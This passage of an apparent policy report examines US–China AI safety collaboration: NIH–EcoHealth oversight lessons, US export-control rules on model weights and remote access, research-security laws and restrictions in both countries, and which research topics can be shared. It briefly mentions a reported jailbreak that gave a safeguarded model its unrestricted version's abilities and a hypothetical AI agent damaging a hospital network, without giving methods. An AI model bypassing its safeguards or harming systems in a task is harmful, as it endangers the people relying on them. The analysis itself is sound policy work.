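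The dispute over genome copies also suggests a problem for AI testing. Suppose two laboratories agree to stop if a model "succeeds at least half the time" at a certain cyberattack. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts is well below the limit. But if testers count a success whenever at least one of ten attempts works, the rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and they should stop. If the laboratories count differently, each could believe that it had kept the agreement. AI researchers can repeat such a test thousands of times, so they have less excuse for an ambiguous result than researchers who test only a few mice.

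### A funder needs access to records that it can enforce

EcoHealth's agreements gave it the right to examine and audit Wuhan's records, and its staff met Wuhan's scientists in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019. This arrangement worked reasonably well until the pandemic made the records politically sensitive. By then NIH had also stopped the funding, the Americans' main means of pressure.

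If NIH had followed its own 30-day rule, it would have asked for the late report by the end of October 2019, while Wuhan was still cooperating. The Americans therefore lost much of their chance to see the records because of ordinary carelessness rather than Chinese secrecy. The problem extended beyond China. The title of another audit, HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required*, refers to missing audit reports from foreign grant recipients in general.

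NIH has since changed its rules to collect records earlier. Since January 2024, its grant agreements have had to give American recipients access to foreign partners' notebooks and data at least once a year, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Research* (2023). NIH also changed its computer system so that recipients of certain grants cannot get the next period's money until the agency has accepted their progress report. These changes are probably more useful than a stronger right to demand records after a crisis, because a Chinese laboratory under government pressure may ignore any contract. NIH also promised to define "immediate notification" within 90 days of the audit, but HHS Office of Inspector General's *National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards*, which tracks the audit's recommendations, still listed this one as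 open in July 2026.

An AI project could make records much harder to withhold, because computers can log every experiment automatically and store a copy in each country as the work proceeds. If both teams have the same model and code, the Americans can also rerun a suspicious experiment themselves, which would be slower and riskier with a virus.

Complete records would make leakage worse, though, because each side's log would show the other which approaches had failed. Virologists have secrets too, but in the Wuhan case the Americans wanted the notebooks mainly for safety. In AI, such records could also be valuable to a competitor. Complete logs are therefore easiest to justify for experiments on public models using methods both sides plan to publish. Even then, they cover only the experiments the partner chooses to run on the shared system.

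### Passing money through a third body weakens control

NIH had no direct relationship with the Wuhan institute. Federal rules made EcoHealth responsible for monitoring the institute, and NIH monitored EcoHealth mainly by reading its reports. EcoHealth also needed the institute's scientists to carry out the research it had promised, which gave it a reason not to press them too hard.

This arrangement was common. GAO looked at American funding from 2014 to 2021 for three Chinese institutions: Wuhan University, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. NIH gave $200,000 directly to Wuhan University, while the three together received more than $2 million through other organisations. GAO's wider study, *Federal Spending* (2023), found at least $48 million in American funding for recipients in China between 2017 and 2021, but could not establish the total because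 the data were incomplete. The Washington Times (2023), citing GAO's work, reports that there are no data on money that a partner passes on again.

Direct grants would not necessarily have been safer, since the 81 missing audit reports were due from organisations that NIH funded directly. An intermediary can also be useful. EcoHealth knew the scientists in Wuhan and visited them at least once a year, which NIH staff might not have done. The weakness was that NIH relied on EcoHealth's reports and failed to notice when one was missing.

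Joint AI safety research may avoid much of this problem because most current proposals would not send American money to Chinese laboratories. If each government pays its own scientists, neither has to audit the other's spending. Go-betweens such as Concordia AI mostly share information and make introductions.

An American sponsor might instead provide computing power or access to a model. It could keep both on its own machines, watch how the partner used them and cut off access within minutes, which NIH could not do with a virus in a Wuhan freezer. But if the partner gave its password to another laboratory, the sponsor, like NIH, would not know who was doing the work or what the work was.

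### One disputed project can discredit a whole field

A subaward of less than $600,000 helped bring about rules that now apply to all federally funded life-science research. The rules may also hinder research that protects people. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI welcomed parts of the 2025 order but warned that it also threatened work essential to pandemic preparedness. The Cox report had a similar effect on exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories.

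But the grant was not the only cause. Gain-of-function research was controversial before COVID-19, as the 2014 funding pause shows. The pandemic also killed millions of people, and without it few politicians would have cared about a late progress report. A badly run AI project that harmed nobody would probably cause a smaller reaction.

Joint AI safety research might still be easier to discredit than virology was. Virologists had decades of results and many institutions to defend them, while US–China work on AI safety has few established projects and many powerful opponents. Suppose an AI agent damaged an American hospital network, and reporters found that the Chinese laboratory that built it had once tested agents with an American university. Even if the university's work had nothing to do with the accident, politicians could demand an end to all such projects long before investigators established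 that.

Investigators may be able to clear an AI project faster than a virology project, because computers can record what an agent did. OpenAI and two outside groups published reports on the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks, whereas the origin of COVID-19 was still in dispute more than five years later. But those reports required records from the company that ran the agents. An American university accused of contributing to a Chinese accident would also need its partner's records, and it could end up in EcoHealth's position if it asked for them only after the accident.

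## Export controls and what they allow

US export law already applies to joint AI safety research, and it allows more than the political debate might suggest. An American professor doesn't need a licence to write a paper with a colleague in Beijing about a model that anyone can download, but might need one to send that colleague a private test of a model's hacking ability. The main factor is whether the researchers intend to publish.

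### Four questions about a joint project

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most American goods, software and technical information with civilian uses, including those that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. Most of the wording that matters to a joint project is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations. Researchers have to answer four questions, in this order:

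1. Is it technology or software? Section 772.1 defines technology as, roughly, information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. A recipe for training a model could count. An opinion about AI risk does not, so the EAR do not cover it.
2. Is it published, or on its way to publication? Section 734.7 excludes unclassified material that the public can get and freely pass on, such as a file on an open website. It also excludes a draft, dataset or algorithm that a researcher sends to a foreign co-author, an editor or a reviewer, provided that she intends it to become public if accepted.
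3. Is anyone exporting it? Under section 734.13, sending technology abroad is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the rules treat as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Under section 734.15, a conversation or a look at the code can be enough. People with permanent residence in the United States do not count as foreign persons.
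4. Does the export need a licence? The answer depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the use. Items on the Commerce Control List need licences for some destinations. Everything else that the EAR cover has the label EAR99 and can usually go to China without a licence.

If the answer to the second question is yes, the researchers can normally stop there.

### Research meant for publication

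Section 734.8 also excludes technology and software that arise during fundamental research, or result from it, if the researchers intend to publish. The principle comes from NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan signed in 1985. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Because the exclusion covers what arises during the work, two scientists can discuss an unfinished experiment as freely as the final paper. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the exclusion applies even if no journal accepts the paper.

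The exclusion does not cover information that researchers bring to a project. If an American engineer explains her company's unpublished training method so that a joint experiment will work, the EAR may apply to the explanation because it is an input to the research. Researchers also lose the exclusion for any result they decide to keep secret. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor briefly delays a paper to protect a patent or checks it for the sponsor's own confidential information, but not if the sponsor holds a general veto over publication. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory warns its staff on its export-control page that accepting limits on the citizenship of team members also forfeits the exclusion.

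These conditions can penalise caution. Suppose an American and a Chinese team agree that either may block publication of a finding that would help attackers. This is sensible safety practice, but the researchers would no longer be free to publish, so they would probably lose the exclusion for the whole project. One alternative is voluntary review by the US government. Under section 734.8, research submitted for such a review still counts as intended for publication if the scientists release it in line with that review, though a Chinese co-author may not want the US government to have that role.

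### A partner on the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to deal with them. The requirement usually covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items that could otherwise go to China without a licence. In 2025 BIS added the developer Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has taken part in international work on AI safety.

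Working with a listed partner does not make it illegal to share published work, because the list restricts only items that are subject to the EAR. But mistakes are more serious with a listed partner. An American who sends an unpublished EAR99 file to a researcher at a listed institute may have broken the law, while sending the same file to an unlisted university would probably have no legal consequences. A separate rule, section 744.6, restricts some help that Americans give to foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence, so publication is not a defence for everything researchers do.

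It can be hard to tell whether a partner is covered. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to organisations in which listed ones together own 50% or more. A laboratory owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would have been subject to the same licence requirements as its owners. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. A project that starts before that date may have to check its partner's shareholders again afterwards.

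### Model weights, on and off the control list

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models and required a licence to export them anywhere, with an exception for companies from the United States and certain allies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that the control did not apply to open-weight models. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones, even if their training had used more than 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold. A developer's licence requirement could therefore disappear when someone else, possibly in China, released a better open-weight model.

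Under section 734.9(l), the rule could also require a licence for weights produced in a foreign data centre with controlled American chips, including weights that were only fine-tuned there.

Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to withdraw it. But the text stayed in the regulations, and a year later GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

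BIS removed 4E091 and section 734.9(l) in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). No entry on the Commerce Control List now covers model weights as such. Weights can still be subject to the EAR, and a licence may be required because of who receives them or how they will be used.

The November rule restricts computing power instead. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Most academic safety experiments use far less. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*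 (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent's department was therefore tightening controls on China while he was arranging talks with it on AI safety.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The government has also shown that it can restrict a model without any entry on the list. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak that seemed to give Fable the abilities of Mythos.

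The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. A British or Canadian engineer there could no longer use models she might have helped build. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was narrow. In the demonstration the company had seen, the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government did not publish contrary evidence.

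Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick did not rely on 4E091, which was still in the regulations.

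Both grounds have weaknesses. A risk involving Chinese or Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify restricting a Canadian. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

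On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected partners and their foreign staff to use Mythos 5, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable stayed restricted until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models, ending the order after 18 days. This did not settle whether a model's answer can be an export, so a joint project that depends on a company's model could still suddenly lose access.

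Amodei's refusal to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos did not depend on any such order, because export law can forbid a company to share a model but does not require it to. Anthropic had limited the first release of Mythos to a group of key partners, so most American organisations could not use it either. Even if the government relaxed every export rule, outside testers would need the developer's consent.

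### A joint paper on a downloadable model

Suppose an American and a Chinese scientist study deception in an open-weight model and plan to publish. The EAR do not apply to the model because anyone can download it, which makes it published. Some developers attach conditions to their weights, however, and such a model may not count as published because section 734.7 requires that people be free to pass the material on. The scientists can exchange drafts under the same section, and section 734.8 allows them to discuss the work and share unpublished results. This is true even if the Chinese scientist works for an organisation on the Entity List.

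The risk comes from what the researchers discuss outside the joint project. If the American also works for a frontier developer, she might mention how her company avoids the problem they are studying in its own models. That information did not arise from the joint research. It might be harmless EAR99 information, but sharing even that with a listed partner could require a licence. The researchers can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to use only public inputs.

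### A visitor and an unreleased model

Now suppose that a Chinese researcher without permanent residence visits an American company, which lets her study a model it has not released. The intention to publish her findings does not help with the model itself, which the company is supplying as an input. How the rules apply depends on what she receives:

| What the visitor receives | Likely treatment under the EAR |
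|---|---|
| Answers from the model | Not an export under BIS's earlier advice, but an export on the reasoning of the June order |
| The model's source code | A deemed export to China |
| The model's weights | Probably a deemed export, if weights count as technology |
| An explanation of how the company trained it | A deemed export, if the explanation counts as technology |
| A password that opens controlled files | Needs a licence if releasing the files would, and the host knows that she will open them |

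The doubt about weights arises because releasing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to a foreigner inside the country is not a deemed export. BIS classified weights as technology under category 4E091, but that category no longer exists.

Even a deemed export may not need a licence. Now that 4E091 is gone, the weights are probably EAR99 unless some other entry describes them or the government sends another letter. The law might therefore allow the company to show an unlisted visitor far more than it would want to. But if the visitor works for a listed laboratory and her hosts know she will take the technology home, they are exporting to that laboratory and will need a licence.

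### A shared test of hacking ability

A test set for cyber ability is the hardest of the three cases, because publishing the tasks would let developers train on them and make the scores much less informative. If the two teams keep the tasks private, however, they cannot rely on the exclusions for published work. They could promise to publish after a year, but section 734.8 would cover the material only once the restriction on publishing had expired.

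Whether they can share a test set without a licence then depends on its contents. A list of questions about computer security would probably be EAR99, and an unlisted Chinese university could receive it without a licence. A realistic test may also contain working attacks and tools for delivering them. The Commerce Control List covers some software and technology of this kind, so sending such a test to China could require a licence. The success rate alone would probably not count as technology, because it isn't needed to build anything.

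Section 734.10 also excludes from the controls some technology and software that people release while developing a standard, if they intend to publish the standard. This covers EAR99 material and a few other categories, so experts could draft a common testing procedure together, even with a listed organisation. They could publish the procedure with a few sample tasks, and each country could write its own private tasks. The two countries' scores would be less comparable than scores on a shared set, but neither side would have to send the other a working attack.

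Encryption offers only limited help. Under section 734.18, storing technology with strong end-to-end encryption is not an export, but the exemption does not apply to data deliberately stored in China. The Chinese team would also need to be able to read the test to run it.

### Conferences and sanctioned institutions

Some scientific organisations have been stricter than the law requires. In 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a large publisher of computing research, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the US Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List. It dropped the ban within days, after the department clarified the rules.

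NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, faced a similar dispute in March 2026. It told authors in its instructions that it could not provide services such as peer review to sanctioned institutions, and linked to a government search tool that included the Entity List. Chinese scientific societies protested, and one called for a boycott. The organisers soon apologised, blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers, and said the restriction applied only to the Treasury's separate list of people and organisations subject to financial sanctions.

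The correction fits the export rules. A manuscript sent to the organisers of an open conference counts as published under section 734.7, so having an author on the Entity List is no reason to reject it. Treasury sanctions, however, can prohibit providing services to someone, whatever the paper contains.

### Whether the exclusion is too generous

Critics of the exclusion can argue that it lets researchers decide for themselves what to exempt from control. The EAR do not apply to a way of training models with fewer chips if the researchers intend to publish it, no matter how much it might help a Chinese developer that cannot buy enough chips. H3 and Hyena, the efficient designs that drew on interpretability research, reached China through published research. The exclusion also covers conversations during the research, which may pass on know-how that never appears in the paper.

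Defenders reply that closing this gap would harm American science more than Chinese science. If unpublished results needed licences, the rules on deemed exports would apply first to Chinese students and colleagues inside American laboratories. American researchers would also find it harder to work with Chinese scientists, their most common foreign co-authors in AI safety. A developer in Beijing could still read papers from Britain or Canada and do its own research.

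This reply is persuasive against a broad restriction, but less so against a narrow one on a few techniques that only Americans have. Officials would still have to recognise those techniques before publication. Work on H3 began with small tests of memory, and an official reading the first results would have had little reason to stop it.

The publication exclusion may also be less of a concern than the treatment of unpublished training methods. The exclusion does not cover methods that companies keep secret, but many of these are probably EAR99, so a company could explain them to an unlisted Chinese firm without a licence. For the most part, commercial secrecy protects these methods better than export law does.

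## Research-security rules in the United States and China

Research-security rules concern who employs researchers, who pays them and whom they work with, whereas export controls cover goods, software and technical information. Export law allows an American professor to publish a paper on an open-weight model with a scientist at a listed Beijing institute, but the same paper could soon break the terms of her grant if the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds her research.

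### What American researchers must disclose

In January 2021 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33). It requires scientists who apply for federal grants to disclose their other jobs and appointments, their other research funding, and any foreign government talent programme they take part in. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also run a research-security programme that covers cybersecurity, foreign travel and staff training.

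Under disclosure rules alone, a professor may hold a post in Shanghai if she reports it and the funding agency accepts it, but hiding it can be expensive. In August 2026, Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle civil allegations that it had not disclosed employees' Chinese affiliations on NASA and NSF projects, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon*.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 denies federal research awards to anyone in a "malign" talent programme. Talent programmes are schemes through which a government recruits experts from abroad. A programme is malign if it rewards the scientist for something improper, such as handing over intellectual property or concealing the arrangement, and its sponsor is in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea or on certain American lists. The act exempts ordinary publication, conferences and projects based on open, reciprocal exchange,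 so a joint safety paper would not normally fall under the ban.

### The science and technology agreement

Cooperation between US and Chinese government agencies rests on a separate agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* describes it as an umbrella for roughly 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements, in fields from agriculture to nuclear safety.

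The United States and China amended their science and technology cooperation agreement on 13 December 2024 and extended it for five years. McKenzie (2024) reports in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* that it now covers only basic research and explicitly excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies. These include AI and quantum computing, according to The Watch's *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives earthquake sensor data as an example of what the agreement still covers.

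The exclusion of AI from the agreement has little direct effect on universities, because the agreement neither permits nor forbids a professor's paper with a colleague in China. The exclusion matters more for CAISI, the government body that would probably do any official joint testing. Such testing would probably need a new mandate from the AI dialogue. One could argue that the agreement already allows it, because testing a model is not developing one and the sub-agreements include standards and metrology, the speciality of CAISI's parent institute. But the officials who kept AI out of the agreement would be unlikely to accept this reading.

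A legal commentary, China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), concedes that the agreement has probably benefited China more than the United States. It argues that Americans now have more to gain, because China leads in some fields.

### From disclosure to prohibition

Some members of Congress want to end US–China research collaborations. In September 2025 the House passed the SAFE Research Act as part of its annual defence bill. The act would have cut off federal funding to researchers who collaborated with "foreign adversaries". According to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025), collaboration would have included taking part in conferences, and the penalties would have applied to collaborations from the previous five years. BioCentury's *House passes bill that would end most U.S.-China academic research collaborations*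 (2025) cites a study of 8,575 tumours by the US National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities as an example of what the act would have barred.

According to the American Institute of Physics, two university associations complained that Congress had never carefully debated the act. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) warned that the act's vague idea of "affiliation" invited biased enforcement. Negotiators left the act out of the final defence bill that December.

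John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, tried again in May 2026 with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA Act. The bill drops the five-year lookback and applies only to work done under a federal award. No award could support research with an organisation on any of more than a dozen government lists, or with a person "associated" with such an organisation, a term the bill does not define. Co-authorship, data sharing and joint supervision of students would all count as research with them. An agency could grant a waiver for a scientific purpose that it could not reasonably achieve otherwise, but would have to justify the waiver to Congress within 30 days.

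Moolenaar also offered the proposal as an amendment to the next defence bill, according to NAICU's *Washington Update*. A June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), adds exceptions that matter for AI. One would let Americans use data and software that anyone can lawfully get without restriction, which would cover many Chinese open-weight models. Another would exclude papers with 25 or more co-authors from the definition of co-authorship, which might allow a large international review but not a four-person paper on probes. In mid-October the committee was still urging Congress to pass the SIRA Act.

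NSF announced a similar ban without waiting for Congress. Its letter of 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, says that reducing the risk case by case is no longer sufficient. Starting during the 2027 fiscal year, leading researchers on an NSF project may not work on it with a listed organisation or its employees, and may not hold a post at such an organisation or take its money while the award lasts. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 lists of restricted organisations. The lists cover nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*.

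The US government drew up several of these lists for other purposes. *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (胡, 2026), a commentary in China's official *Science and Technology Daily*, points out that the Entity List does not restrict published fundamental research, and that another list only keeps companies out of the American military's supply chain. This is a fair legal point, but NSF could answer that a government may allow a collaboration without wanting to fund it.

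### The Pentagon's audits

The Pentagon keeps its own list of risky foreign institutions under Section 1286 of a 2018 defence act. The July 2026 update has 130 names, mostly Chinese. The department cannot fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with any of them unless it grants a waiver. In August it ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign ties, and in October it announced that they had taken more than 80 "termination-related actions".

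Some of these terminations were "precautionary" and involved organisations that were not on the list, according to the Pentagon's release, reprinted as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*. The release does not give the number. Universities evidently found it safer to end some permitted relationships than to defend them. The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026) reports that Virginia Tech will close a joint undergraduate programme with Xidian University after this academic year instead of in 2029.

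The Straits Times' *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* reports that Moolenaar has asked the Pentagon to add 58 universities and 62 laboratories to the list, including Tsinghua University. Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, two of the Chinese scholars who have made detailed proposals for AI exchanges with the United States, work at Tsinghua.

### Counting papers with military-linked institutions

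Moolenaar's committee bases much of its case on counts of papers. Its September 2024 report, *CCP on the Quad*, found about 8,800 papers from roughly a decade in which researchers with Pentagon funding had Chinese co-authors. More than 2,000 of them had a co-author from what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025, connected to awards worth more than $2.5 billion. More than half had a defence-linked co-author.

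The investigators essentially looked for papers that acknowledged American funding and listed an author at a Chinese institution, then checked whether the institution had defence ties. This method shows that the collaborations were common, but it is a poor measure of what China gained.

Scientists often acknowledge every grant they hold. If a $2 million grant supports ten papers and one has a Chinese co-author, the committee's method connects the whole $2 million to China, although the joint paper may have cost a tenth of that and the Chinese author may have received nothing. A university with military contracts also employs many people who have never worked on one. Publication dates can mislead too. Virginia Tech told the Pentagon that its recent papers with Shandong University came from a collaboration that had ended in 2019. Moolenaar concedes part of the problem in his own amendment,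 which excludes very large collaborations and people named on a paper without their consent.

These papers were also public, so the only leakage was what the Chinese scientists learned before publication or never wrote down. The counts do not measure that and could understate it, since they leave out visits that produced no paper.

In October 2026 the House committee released more than 700 pages of NSF investigators' records, which are better evidence of misconduct. The Tribune's *US House Committee urges passage of SIRA Act* says the records describe undisclosed Chinese appointments and pay, in some cases over many years. Such cases are stronger support for enforcing the disclosure rules than for banning collaborations that scientists openly report.

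### China's rules on secrets, data and travel

The most serious rules facing Chinese scientists are vague. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers state secrets as well as other documents and data "related to national security and interests". Nobody outside the security services can say with confidence whether that includes an unpublished evaluation of a Chinese model. The law also lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving the country if they think the trip could endanger national security. Under a separate secrets law, people with access to classified material need approval to travel abroad.

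China's data rules are less strict than their reputation suggests. Companies and institutes need a security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, but in March 2024 regulators exempted data from academic cooperation if it contains neither personal information nor important data. Most test results for a public model would probably qualify for this exemption, though logs of real users' conversations might not. China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that need an export licence, and in 2020 it added some AI techniques, including personalised recommendation and interactive interfaces.

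Travel restrictions may be the tighter limit in practice. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal Chinese companies' progress or that the Americans might detain them. Soon afterwards *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These are press reports of informal restrictions, so it is hard to know how many people they affect or how strictly they are applied. They presumably most affect staff at frontier developers, who have the most to contribute to a joint test.

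Beijing presents itself as defending open science in this dispute. After the Pentagon announced its audit results, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of forcing universities to choose sides and promised "necessary measures" in response, according to Global Times' *MOFCOM slams US curbs on research ties with China, vows necessary countermeasures*. The ministry did not mention China's own restrictions.

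### What the screening has cost

The best evidence on the harms of research-security rules comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Its stated purpose was to fight economic espionage, but many of the academics it prosecuted were charged with hiding Chinese affiliations, not stealing secrets. *MIT Technology Review* identified 77 cases by late 2021. Only about a quarter involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Several prosecutions of academics failed.

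*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. Frightened scientists may have been more willing to respond, and those who had thought about leaving may not go. The same project found from publication records that more US-based scientists of Chinese origin had been moving to China, although the rise began before the China Initiative.

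Other studies compare groups of scientists over time:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), *Building a Wall Around Science* | Ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others | Students 16% less likely to start an American PhD between 2016 and 2019; scientists in the US 2–6% less productive |
| Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* | American life scientists who had worked with China with those who had worked with other countries | The first group became less productive after NIH began investigating foreign ties in 2018 |
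| Aghion and colleagues (2023), *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-authors?* | Chinese researchers with and without earlier American co-authors | The average quality of the first group's papers fell |

None of these studies fully isolates the effect of the China Initiative. Visa rules, trade disputes and the pandemic fell in the same years, and Flynn and colleagues measured the effect of political tension in general. Still, their study and the one by Jia and colleagues used different data, and both found a loss to American science. Aghion and colleagues found a loss to Chinese science. None of the three studies measures AI safety research separately.

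### What it prevented

Nobody has a comparable estimate of the benefits, because scientists who were deterred from passing on secrets leave no record. The available records are of violations. *Science* reported in 2023 that 103 of the 246 scientists NIH had investigated over foreign ties had lost their jobs. Some had seriously deceived the agency, but a dismissal for an undisclosed grant does not show whether any technology left the country.

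The study by Aghion and colleagues may be the best evidence that restrictions reduce leakage, though that was not its purpose. If Chinese researchers' papers got worse when they lost American partners, those partners had been giving them something they did not get from reading American papers. The effect was stronger in fields where the United States led. But Flynn and colleagues found that researchers in China began citing American work much less, with no apparent effect on their average productivity. Both results can be true if researchers learn more from a co-author than from reading a paper, which fits the evidence on tacit knowledge.

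Screening can also cause leakage. According to the think tank MacroPolo, about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had come from China, slightly more than had come from the United States. If one of them takes a job in Beijing because they feel under suspicion, a Chinese laboratory gains far more than it could from a short joint project. Screening would have to prevent many leaks at workshops to make up for a few such moves.

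For these reasons the disclosure rules seem easier to justify than the newer bans. They require some paperwork from honest scientists and expose the kind of hidden payments that investigators found. A ban based on lists also applies regardless of the research subject. Bucknall and colleagues note that few existing tools for managing the risks of cooperation address the particular technology involved. NSF's planned rule would forbid work with listed partners and would not restrict work with others, whether the study concerns published probes or unpublished training methods.

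## Which research topics can be shared

Governments and researchers could also sort joint projects by subject rather than by partner. Five questions would help them do it:

1. Does the result raise performance? A finding that makes models better at ordinary tasks helps a rival, even if the researchers cared only about safety.
2. Does the work require either side to show unreleased models or methods?
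3. Does it touch military or other state secrets?
4. Does it give the partner access to systems, such as an account on a computing cluster or a visit to a data centre?
5. Can the researchers publish the result in full? If so, a rival gains mainly a head start and whatever it picks up in conversation.

Some answers matter more than others, so they can't simply be added up. A state secret can rule out a project by itself, while a small performance gain may hardly matter if the paper will be published next month. A bad answer is often a reason to change the project. For example, researchers who planned to use an unreleased model could ask whether a public one would work.

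The table applies the questions to eight topics, roughly from the easiest to share to the hardest:

| Topic | Raises performance? | Shows unreleased models or methods? | Touches state secrets? | Gives access to systems? | Publishable in full? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols and incident definitions | No | No | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Evaluation science | Rarely, apart from elicitation | No | No | No | Yes |
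| Verification of claims about models and computing | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, during inspections | The methods, but not what inspectors see |
| Interpretability | Sometimes | Not with open-weight models | No | No | Yes |
| Alignment training | Often | Not with open-weight models | No | No | Usually |
| Security of model weights | No | If partners discuss real defences | Sometimes | If partners test real defences | General standards only |
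| Tests of biological and cyber ability | Yes, if developers train on them | Often | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Shared computing facilities | Yes, if a partner misuses them | No | Rarely | Yes | The research, usually |

Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas in more detail, using their four risks of cooperation. They judged verification and protocols easier to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against the harder two. The table mostly matches their ranking. The main difference is that they treat evaluations as one area, even though it includes some of the safest topics and some of the most dangerous.

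### Common words and procedures

Protocols agreed between two countries, such as procedures for testing models before release, mostly record what both already know. Bucknall and colleagues therefore see little risk that either country will gain capability or learn a secret. RAND suggests that the United States might do best to avoid technical subjects altogether and discuss risk-management frameworks, red lines, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. Americans may have something to learn about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations already required some form of it by January 2025. RAND admits that better procedures could still encourage bolder use of AI.

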